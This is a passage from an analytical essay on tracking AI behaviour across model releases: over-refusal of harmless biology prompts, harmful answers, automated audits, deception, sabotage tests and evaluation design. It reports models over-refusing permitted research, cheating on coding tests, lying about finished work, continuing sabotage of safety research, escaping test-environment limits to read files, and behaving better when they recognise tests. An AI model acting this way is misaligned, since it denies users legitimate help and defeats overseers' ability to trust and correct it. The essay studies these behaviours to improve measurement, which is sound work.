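Refusals in three successive Claude models show a different pattern. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 biology research prompts to 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The prompts come in 47 groups of three. Each group describes the same kind of protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Each model received every prompt five times.

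Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time. Going by the majority of the five responses to each prompt, no prompt switched between answered and refused. Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of the time. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

Weidener and colleagues tested this change by pairing individual answers. Of 703 pairs, 112 changed towards refusal and 1 away from it, which gives a McNemar statistic of 10.4 before any correction. But the 112 changes come from 23 prompts, almost five per prompt, so the repeats add very little independent evidence.

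When prompts are the independent unit, 23 changed to refusal and none changed the other way. The statistic falls to 23 / √23, or 4.8, and the exact two-sided *p*-value is 2 / 2²³, about 0.0000002. The refusal rate rose by 16 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 22.

The result also holds under stricter ways of counting. Each of the 23 prompts belongs to a different group of three, so treating each group as one item gives the same *p*-value. The changes fall in seven of the eight task categories and are all towards refusal. If each category counted as a single observation, the *p*-value would be 2 / 2⁷, or 0.016.

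The 141 prompts showed no change between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If the prompts are independent, the rule of three limits the share of similar prompts that would change to about 2%. If each group of three counts as one item, the limit is about 6%. However, all three models refused every prompt in the most dangerous category, so refusals could increase only in the other two categories. Opus 4.6 still answered about 35 of the 141 prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused roughly two thirds of those.

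The whole change came at Opus 4.7, mostly in prompts about harmless human proteins, where refusals rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. A straight line fitted across the releases would show this jump as a steady rise of 8 points per release.

The cause may lie outside the model's weights. The judges attributed 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models to "safety policy", which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard refusal messages. A filter that Anthropic runs alongside the model could produce this pattern. The effect is the same for a researcher whose request is refused, but a change in a filter is weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

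Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected more than 7 million answers from 21 models and describe refusal as stable within families of open models. On one benchmark, though, refusals of harmless prompts rose by nearly a third, from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Al Hasan and Biswas claim that families differ from each other more than generations within a family do, but even that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07), because each family had only a few generations.

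### Harmful answers in two generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) studied harmful answers, not only refusals. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, half with images and half without. The researchers gave these prompts to four models and later to their successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers.

The share of successful attacks rose from 19% to 27% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9% to 19% between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. If the prompts were independent and each generation had received a separate set, the margins of error would be about 3.5 to 5 points. By that measure, Qwen's improvement is borderline. Using the same prompts for both generations probably narrows the margins, but every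 image prompt has a close text-only equivalent, which widens them.

The people who rated the answers are a larger source of uncertainty. Seventeen raters took part in the first phase and twelve in the second, so the panel changed along with the models. The statistical model gives a standard error of about 0.06 for comparing two older language models and about 0.24 for comparing an older one with a newer one.

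A harsher second panel would make all four families look worse, so it can't explain why two became more harmful and two less. But if its strictness added 8 points to every newer model's result, the true change would be zero for GPT, a rise of only 2 points for Claude, and a fall of 15 for Pixtral. The differences between families are therefore more reliable than the change in any one of them.

GPT's overall rise also combines two opposite changes. Attacks with images succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while the success rate of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. These figures come from the results table in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives GPT-4o a text-only rate of 4.3%, which would turn the 4-point fall into a rise of about 22 points. The text-only result for GPT is unusable until the researchers resolve this discrepancy.

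Ford and colleagues call these changes drift, but comparing two releases per family can show only that something changed. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which Kaplan cites, examines drift in moral values.

### Which patterns each survey could find

Only Conlon and Schwardmann's regression and Parikh's two surveys test for a trend over many releases, and all three look for movement in a single direction. The other studies compare groups or neighbouring releases, which works well for detecting abrupt changes and reversals but gives little basis for predicting the next release. Asterisks mark intervals calculated from published rates, intervals, *p*-values or family sizes.

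| Survey | Behaviour | Releases | Items | Estimate | 95% interval | Patterns tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Share of arguments that support the user | 102 | 60 messages | −0.24 points a year since 2024 | −1.8 to +1.3* | Slope |
| Parikh, tag questions | Change in agreement when the user adds "right?" | 59 in six families | 20 decisions | Correlations of −0.50, −0.32 and −0.11 under three wordings | −0.77 to −0.23*; −0.59 to −0.05*; −0.38 to +0.16* | Steady rise or fall |
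| Parikh, one-word answers | Rarity of answers | 58 in six families | 96 prompts | Correlation of −0.27; −0.12 with sizes matched | −0.53 to −0.01*; −0.41 to +0.17* | Steady rise or fall; Claude's reversal only after seeing the data |
| Keough | Sycophancy from 1 to 5, without extra instructions | 8 in three generations | 350 prompts | +0.74, then −0.63 | +0.63 to +0.85; −0.73 to −0.53* | Steps and reversals |
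| Weidener and colleagues | Refusal of biology prompts | 3 | 141 prompts in 47 groups | No prompts changed, then +16 points | At most 2% to 6% of prompts changed*; +10 to +22 points* | Steps |
| Ford and colleagues | Harmful answers | 8 in four families | 726 prompts | GPT +8 points, Claude +10, Pixtral −7, Qwen −5 | About ±3.5 to ±5, excluding the change of raters* | One step per family |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Refusal of harmless prompts | 3 Llama generations | One of four benchmarks | +2.0 points from first to last | – | Differences between families only |

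## What developers' release reports show, and the case of deception

Outside researchers lose access to a model when its developer retires it, but the developer can keep every old version, test it next to the new one, and afford thousands of test sessions per model. Anthropic publishes such comparisons in its system cards. The cards from April to September 2026 show in detail how the company measures behaviour from release to release.

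### How an automated behavioural audit works

The broadest comparisons in the cards come from automated behavioural audits. An investigator model tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit built on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Some involve a user who wants help with something harmful, some give the model a chance to misbehave unasked, and others are routine conversations. The investigator builds a situation from each description by writing the model's standing instructions, playing the user, and inventing tools and their results. If one approach fails, it can rewind and try another, so a session may contain dozens of conversations. Two investigators each worked through the full list, for a total of 2,300 sessions per model tested.

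The judge gives each session a score of up to 10 on each of several dozen behaviours. Anthropic averages each behaviour's scores across all sessions and plots the averages with 95% intervals.

The large number of sessions makes these averages quite precise. Suppose the scores for one behaviour have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 2,300 independent sessions per model, the audit could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.17 points between two models. If both sessions on a scenario always got the same score, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be 0.23 points.

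The audit is much less sensitive to narrow behaviours, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour. For example, a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. If only one session in twenty gives the model an occasion to flatter the user, the evidence about flattery comes from about 115 sessions. Flattery in those sessions would have to worsen by about 0.7 points before the audit could reliably detect it, a change that would move the overall average by less than 0.04.

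### Five audits and five different tests

Anthropic has expanded the audit with almost every model. In the table, "helpful-only" means a version without the usual safeguards, which is less likely to refuse investigative tasks.

| Model | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Investigators | Judge | Older models named in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 1,150 | 2,300 | Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards; Mythos Preview | The same two | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
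| Opus 4.8 | 1,300 | 2,600 | Mythos Preview; helpful-only Opus 4.7 | The same two | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | 1,450 | 2,900 | A helpful-only Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (July) | 1,600 | 3,200 | Helpful-only Opus 4.8; a Mythos model | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 2,100 | 4,100 | Mythos 5; helpful-only Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 |

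Anthropic describes the Opus 4.8 audit as the same version it used for Mythos Preview, but the Opus 4.8 audit had 150 more scenarios and a different pair of investigators. Before Sonnet 5, Anthropic changed the investigator so much that it warned the new results were "incomparable" with its earlier ones for Mythos 5. A better investigator draws out more bad behaviour, so scores can rise from one release report to the next even if the models' behaviour has not changed.

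New scenarios can have the same effect. Suppose sessions designed to tempt a model into deception average 4 points for deception and all others average 1. If the share of tempting sessions grows from 10% to 15%, the overall average rises from 1.30 to 1.45 even though the model hasn't changed.

Even the definition of sycophancy changed. Up to Sonnet 5, the cards defined it as unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". From Opus 5 onwards, they define it as "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", so a model that apologises too much now counts as sycophantic.

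For these reasons, scores from different cards don't form a single series. Comparisons within one card are much more reliable, because Anthropic reruns the older models under the new audit. When Mythos 5 was unavailable for testing before Sonnet 5's launch, Anthropic left it out of the comparison instead of reusing its old scores.

These reruns also allow indirect comparisons between models from different audits. Opus 4.8 appears in the audit for Opus 5, and Opus 5 appears in the audit for Mythos 5.1. Adding the two differences gives an estimate of the change from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1, with about 1.4 times the standard error of a single comparison. Adding three differences raises this to about 1.7 times. The method also assumes that a new audit shifts every model's score equally. Anthropic could check this, because Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were all in the last two audits. Opus 5 did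 better than the other two both times, which is mildly reassuring.

None of the older models that the cards name takes part in all five audits, so the series has no anchor release.

### What the audits found

In order of release, the results go up and down. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on nearly every measure. Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 and matched or beat Mythos Preview on several measures. When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported a level of misaligned behaviour similar to that of Opus 4.8. Misaligned behaviour is the audit's catch-all score, which covers both helping with misuse and harmful acts on the model's own initiative. Sonnet 5 was somewhat worse than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 was the best up to that point. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model was slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

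Much of this movement comes from switching between model lines. Within a line, the cards compare a release directly with its predecessor four times: Opus 4.7 with 4.8, Opus 4.8 with 5, Sonnet 4.6 with 5, and Mythos 5 with 5.1. The newer model did better every time. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight (*p* = 0.125), so the pattern is suggestive but not statistically significant. The four results may not be independent, since the lines probably share training methods.

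Some of the scenarios may also favour newer models. To study reckless actions, Anthropic restarts real sessions in which an earlier model did something destructive. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model which misbehaved just as often, but in different situations, would look better on such a test. In a separate experiment, Anthropic restarted sessions from both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Each model repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time, even in sessions where it had originally misbehaved. Sessions chosen for a bad outcome tend to turn out better on a second try. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both sets of sessions, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whose sessions were used. In the main audit, Anthropic found that this choice made little difference.

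### Leike's case that alignment improved during 2025

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, used results of this kind to argue in January 2026 that models' alignment had improved greatly. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls being nervous early in 2025. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, was expanding quickly, and the first models trained heavily with it behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates.

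Leike's chart of audit scores shows a large improvement over six months. Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both released on 22 May. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

The Anthropic part of this trend consists of four models, two from each of two lines. Two pairs have only four possible orderings, so the two-sided *p*-value cannot be lower than 2/4, or 0.5, even when both pairs improve. Adding one improving pair from OpenAI and one from Google lowers it to 0.125. Even if the audits establish that these newer models behave better than the older ones, that is weak evidence about how the next models will behave. The Opus line alone now has at least six releases, from Opus 4 to Opus 5. If a single audit covered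 six releases and each did better than the one before, the *p*-value would be 0.003.

Leike's argument also rests on the effect of an intervention. Anthropic wrote training data to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this behaviour fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests. A sudden drop after an intervention is better evidence of cause and effect than a line through four points. But such interventions also make the past trend a weaker guide to the future, because each model's score then depends on what the developer chose to fix.

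The most serious objections concern the measurement. Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment available, though "very imperfect", and says it has guided Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment. When developers use a measure to choose their fixes, it tends to improve faster than the behaviour it represents, much as Parikh suspected happened with the "right?" questions. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping the tools, prompts and detailed scenario designs of its audits out of training.

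The investigators and judges in the main audits are also Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement between evaluators from one family may reflect assumptions they share. A commenter on Leike's post similarly argued that human science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different ones, whereas closely related models doing automated research may all miss the same thing. Running more audit sessions would not reveal an error that all the evaluators share.

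Later evidence was mixed. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had scored better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's audits, but the company had raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A model's average audit score can improve while its rare failures become more dangerous because it is more capable.

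### Which falsehoods count as deception

Deception is harder to track than most behaviours because small differences in definition change the result. The audits define user deception as unprompted and intentional, and have separate scores for leaving out important facts, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and deceiving a user on an operator's instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model's response to a visual puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, the model guessed B because B is the "typical answer" to puzzles like this. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent, as if it had worked through the geometry. Judges might disagree about whether this was a lie or overconfidence. The audit recorded a large improvement on user deception for Opus 5, but the card's summary reports a surprising number of cases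 in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in the audit, but it did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on MASK, another test Anthropic uses. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or operator pushes it to. Opus 5 held to its belief on 95% of prompts, Mythos 5 on 91% and Mythos 5.1 on 85%. The July card gives a sample of 904 prompts. If the later test was the same size, the 10-point drop from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be sampling noise (95% interval about 7 to 13 points).

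Anthropic explains that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with an operator's false claim when it judges that the claim would do little harm. This will probably bother people who want to trust what a company's chatbot says about its products, though it may not much bother those who worry about a model secretly working against its users.

Training records offer a longer series. Anthropic used one classifier to flag clear-cut cases in which a model's final report on its work contradicted what it had done. On shared training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.46% by Sonnet 4.6. More recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, and Mythos 5.1 was at 0.18%. Over each model's full set of training tasks, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a clear trend. However, the full sets differ between models, and the figures for the shared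 tasks look more like a drop after the first two models than a steady decline.

Training produces enough data to measure such low rates. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.3% takes about 39,000 independent attempts per model, and Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million attempts from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The remaining weakness is the classifier. If newer models made subtler false claims, a classifier that flags only blatant ones would flag fewer, and the models would appear to have improved.

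Reports from everyday use are less informative. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A rise from 0.004% to 0.008% would double the number of incidents without changing that statement.

### Sabotage in five models

The UK AI Security Institute's tests for the Opus 5 card come closer to a proper series, because the institute retested four older models with its current methods. In one test, the model takes over AI safety research that an AI agent has already begun to sabotage. The testers record whether the model actively continues the sabotage, whether its private reasoning matches its output, and how well it can tell a real session from an artificial copy when asked.

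| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the sabotage | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Reasoning and output disagree | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Tells real sessions from copies | 72% | 86% | 95% | 84% | 88% |

Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 trials, or 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.5%. If Opus 4.8 had the same number of trials, it continued the sabotage about 12 times, and the difference would be significant (*p* = 0.01). This *p*-value assumes independent trials, and the institute warns that its tests covered only a limited range of scenarios.

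Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 17 times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's general audit had rated the two models about equal. Opus 5, released after both, had the lowest rate of the five models. The rates vary so much between releases that a straight line fitted to them would be almost useless for predicting the next model's rate.

Combining these figures with older ones would create false trends. In April, outside testers reported that a late pre-release version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases. By July the figure for the released version was 1.7%, but the testing methods had changed as well as the model. The testers in April also found a mismatch between reasoning and output in 65% of the cases in which Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, compared with a July figure of 5.0%. The July mismatch figures can't be shares of the same kind of cases, because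 Opus 5 continued the sabotage in only two cases, and its figure of 1.6% would amount to less than one case.

### When models recognise the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. This evaluation awareness is especially a problem for measuring deception, because a deceptive model would be the most likely to act differently when tested.

In Anthropic's audits, the rate at which models mention being tested has risen and fallen across versions. It peaked with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in 2025. Such comments were about 30% more common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, an increase Anthropic attributes mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrases its refusals. Opus 5 made fewer such comments than the models before it.

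Models have improved more consistently at recognising tests. In the institute's comparison of real sessions with artificial copies, accuracy rose from 72% to 95% across three Opus releases, and from 84% to 88% between the two Mythos models. Yet Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of sessions in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has found signs of this by examining models' internal activity.

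If later versions of a model are better at recognising tests, measured deception can fall even when the rate that users would encounter has not. In an invented example, a model deceives users in 2% of the test sessions it recognises as tests. In all other sessions, it deceives them at its true rate, the same rate users would encounter.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions recognised as tests | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
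| Measured deception if the true rate stays at 10% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| A true rate that rises instead | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Measured deception if the true rate rises | 9.2% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

In the steady case, measured deception falls from 9.2% to 4.4% while users notice no difference. With 1,000 independent sessions per release, that fall is more than four standard errors, and a larger test would make the false trend look even more certain. In the other case, the test shows an improvement even though deception gets worse with every release.

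Discarding the sessions in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. If the model mentions half of the tests it recognises, the measured rate in the remaining sessions still falls from 9.6% to 5.7% in the steady case. The discarded sessions may also be unusual. For Mythos Preview, clear comments about testing came mainly in the most extreme scenarios or in ones designed to reveal that they were tests.

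The real effect seems to be smaller than in this example, at least for the models that Anthropic has examined. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and reran its tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that reports "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and little effect elsewhere. The blogger agreed that awareness was not yet distorting the results much.

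Leike reaches a similar conclusion from Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed training data that it found was causing much of the awareness, and the finished model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse. This is useful evidence, but it concerns one model, and Leike does not extend the conclusion to other developers' models. A trend across releases would need the same check on each release, because the effect could grow.

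### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully repeat its audits. The company keeps most of the scenarios private so that they don't end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise them.

Anthropic has released a smaller public version of its audit, called Petri, which can test models from different developers. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used Petri with judge models from three companies, which reduces the problem of Claude models judging each other. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on most measures. But the comparison used only 362 sessions per model, so if Petri's scores vary as much as the main audit's, their standard errors are about 2.5 times as large.

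Some behaviours are too rare for either version to measure well. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions would change this, and calls it an inherent limit of behavioural testing. It also lists areas that the audit covers weakly, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English.

An outside partner found one of these rare behaviours in 2026. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, exploited a flaw in the partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to read. Fable 5 had done the same thing, but the behaviour looked new until the partner searched its older records. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5, so that model can't be compared with the others on this behaviour.

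## How to design an evaluation suite that can detect slow drift

Many gaps in these comparisons cannot be filled later because the old model is gone or nobody kept its answers. Testers can avoid most of these gaps by planning the series in advance.

The plan starts with the smallest drift that matters and the date by which the tester must find it. Suppose a developer releases a model every six weeks and wants to detect, within ten releases (a little over a year), a rise in sycophancy from 30% to 35%, in refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 7%, or in deception from 0.5% to 1%. The deadline affects the number of test items needed as much as the size of the drift does. After two releases, a steady rise would have added only 1 point to sycophancy, and detecting 1 point instead of 5 takes about 25 times as many items.

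### Estimating the noise with a pilot

The sample-size formulas need variances that the tester doesn't yet know. The tester can estimate them with a pilot that runs a few hundred items two or three times on each of two successive releases. The pilot needs two releases because the tester has to know how much the change between them varies from item to item. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their programming problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half, and were off by about 0.1 on average.

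Results from older models can partly replace the pilot. Qiu used public results from ten systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much noise a tester would add by drawing 40 tasks from only a few code repositories. For designs with at least two repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems, and using three systems worked nearly as well as using ten. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Individual systems varied a lot around the median, so a tester should recalculate once the new release has its own results.

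### Choosing items, repeats and releases

The tester can use the pilot's variances to decide how to divide the budget between new items and repeated answers. Let *V* be the variance across items of the true change between two releases, and *W* the sum of the two releases' response variances. If *n* items each get *K* responses from each release, the variance of the measured change is (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

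Now suppose an item costs *a* to write, a response costs *b* to collect and score, and *R* releases will answer each item. The total cost is *n*(*a* + *RKb*). A budget *B* therefore pays for *B* / (*a* + *RKb*) items, and the variance becomes

(*V* + *W*/*K*)(*a* + *RKb*) / *B* = (*Va* + *WRb* + *VRbK* + *Wa*/*K*) / *B*.

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. One grows with *K* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

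*K* = √[(*a* / *Rb*) × (*W* / *V*)].

This is the rule from Zhou and colleagues, with the cost of each item spread over the releases that use it.

Suppose a sycophancy item costs $5 to write and $0.10 per response, with *V* = 0.05 and *W* = 0.16. If ten releases will use it, *K* = √(5 × 3.2) = 4. If only two will, *K* is about 9. A long series should therefore use more items and fewer repeats than a single comparison. With ten releases, two or eight responses per item instead of four would raise the standard error by only 6% for the same money, while one response would raise it by 25%.

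The tester also doesn't have to repeat every item. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that repeats selected tasks and narrows the confidence interval when the repeats agree. With 1,100 responses per model on a coding test, the method's intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

If no more items are available, rewording existing items can be a better use of money than repeating the same prompts. Messing roughly halved the error on MMLU by spending first on items and then on prompt variants. A drift test has to use the same set of wordings for every release, because the choice of baseline wording can weaken or strengthen a trend.

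More releases are harder to get, but a developer can often add them by testing archived ones. A developer who tests six archived releases along with the current model starts with seven data points instead of one.

### Keeping the test the same

Before the series starts, the tester fixes the standing instructions, temperature, token limits, reasoning settings and scoring script. If one of these has to change, running the previous release with both the old and new setup will show how much of the difference between that release and the next comes from the change in setup.

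The core of the suite is a set of items that every release answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set like this and a fresh one. It also suggests counting and inspecting the requests whose type of outcome changed, for example from an answer to a refusal. The persistent set makes comparisons between releases more precise because they are paired, and the fresh set shows whether the results hold on other items.

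Both sets need to stay private, or later models may be trained on them. Outside testers who use a hosted service reveal the items to the provider with every run, so they would benefit from an agreement that the provider will not train on them.

Some items will still need replacing because they leak or go out of date. Suppose a tester replaces 100 of 1,000 sycophancy items, and the current release flatters the user on 32% of the removed items and 38% of the new ones. The swap alone raises the overall rate by 0.6 points, which is more than the drift per release that the developer is trying to detect.

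When a tester replaces items in the suite, an overlap period keeps releases comparable. The tester runs the new items on archived releases before using them, then compares only releases that answered the same items. If the anchor release answers the new items too, later comparisons lose no precision. If only a more recent release does, the tester has to measure the change from the anchor to that release on the old items, measure the change since then on the new items, and add the two. The error for that part of the suite then grows by a factor of about 1.4. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this approach common-person linking. It rarely works well for human exams because few people can sit every version, but an archived model can answer every item.

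Replacement items should also match the originals in topic and type. In Qiu's tests on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the usual 95% intervals contained the right score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels was fixed, but only 58% of the time when it changed between draws.

### When the judge changes

A provider may retire the judge before the series ends, and the tester can't assume that its replacement will be stricter, or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a specially chosen set, but only slightly stricter on the rest. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one.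 In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, all five version changes shifted the judge's severity, but not all in the same direction.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of texts before it replaces the old one. If more than half the scores land on one value, the tester should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the texts changes more than it does when the same judge scores them twice, the tester should rescore the old responses or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, a conversion formula may be enough.

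When the judge changes during a drift series, rescoring every stored response with the new judge is usually simpler and safer than converting scores between judges. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as judge made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 test texts but by 0.73 on a larger set, so a conversion based on the small set would have corrected too little. Rescoring 100,000 stored responses would cost only $156 at the price Li reports for a strong judge, $0.00156 per short call. Rescoring requires the tester to have saved the complete transcripts, not only the scores.

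Rescoring means that one judge scores the whole series, but that judge may still favour the style of certain releases. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces this error. Two or three judges from different developers would help, as would a few hundred human-labelled responses. People can also check whether a better judge score reflects better behaviour.

### When an old release is retired

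With the sycophancy variances above, rerunning an archived release on all 1,000 items alongside each new release can reliably detect a score shift of about 1.8 points caused by changes in the service or the test software. Rerunning it on 250 items can detect a shift of about 3.5 points.

Eventually the provider will shut down the archived release. A new judge can still score its stored answers, but the release can't answer new questions. Before the shutdown, the tester should run it on the whole core and on a reserve of unused items, so that those items can enter the suite later without breaking the link to earlier results. A newer release can take over the reruns once it has answered the same items in the same week as the archived one. Including an open-weight model from the beginning also helps, because the tester can keep a copy that no provider can withdraw.

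If old models were never tested on the new questions, a statistical model can roughly link the old and new results. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale. They kept the estimates for old questions fixed while fitting those for new questions, so old models did not need retesting. With 100 fixed questions per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points. That is impressive for comparing capabilities, but an error of that size could hide slow drift over several releases. The method also needs dozens of reference models, and behaviour may not fit a common scale as well as ability does.

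### Items that stop working

Models can quickly outgrow the score range reported for a test. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses questions on which its reference models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard scored above that range, though the test still separated models well.

A behavioural item is saturated when nearly every release does the right thing on it. Saturated items can't show further improvement, but they can show a relapse, so it makes sense to keep some and run them once per release. Most of the budget should go to items on which releases still differ. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) selects items on which at least one reference model has a success rate from 20% to 80%, and generates new ones when a model falls outside the range the old ones cover.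 Harder items should be added before the old ones saturate, because once every release gets the same score on the old set, running both sets on the same releases can't show how their scores relate.

Items that developers train against are a worse problem, because the scores improve but the behaviour may not. The tester can detect this by giving the fresh items to an archived release as well as the new one. Suppose sycophancy falls by 10 points on the core items between the two releases but stays the same on the fresh items. Most likely, the training covered the core items or something very similar. With 1,000 core items, 300 fresh items and four responses to each, the tester could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points between the change on core items and the change on fresh ones.

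Paraphrasing the items is an easier way to check for memorisation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with a version that means the same, since a model that has memorised an item will do better on the original. Paraphrasing can itself change how often a behaviour appears, so the sign of memorisation is a gap that widens from release to release. Within a company, the people who fix a behaviour should not have access to the items that measure it.

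### One overall score or many

A suite that measures 20 behaviours could report an average or 20 separate scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for reporting an average. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The scenarios put the models under pressure, for instance from a user who claims expertise and pushes for a more flattering verdict. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5.

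Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. A single weighted combination of the 37 scores accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next for only 7.8%. Only self-preservation had a negative weight, and that weight was close to zero. Petrova and Burden suggest that future tests could use a few well-chosen behaviours to represent alignment in general.

If all 20 behaviours worsen together and the errors in their scores are independent, the average can detect a shift about 4.5 times smaller than any single score can. But if only one behaviour worsens, the average moves by a twentieth of the change, and the change has to be about 4.5 times larger to be detectable than it would on that behaviour's own score. Testing all 20 scores separately, with a correction for the number of tests, requires a change only 1.4 times larger than testing the affected score alone.

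The general factor provides limited support for pooling, because it describes differences between companies' models, not changes between one company's releases. The models ranged from small open ones to the best commercial ones, and the factor correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability. Successive releases are more alike in ability, so much of that shared variation would disappear. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that 24 models is a small sample for analysing 37 behaviours.

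Many of the changes that testers have found were narrow, such as GPT-5's refusals about medication abortion. In Li's simulations, when quality dropped in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three budgets, whereas one that tracked each topic separately did.

Separate scores are therefore the safer basis for alarms. The tester can test the average as well by splitting the permitted error, for example with 1% for the average and 4% shared among the 20 behaviours. This makes the separate tests only slightly less sensitive.

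### Cumulative-sum charts

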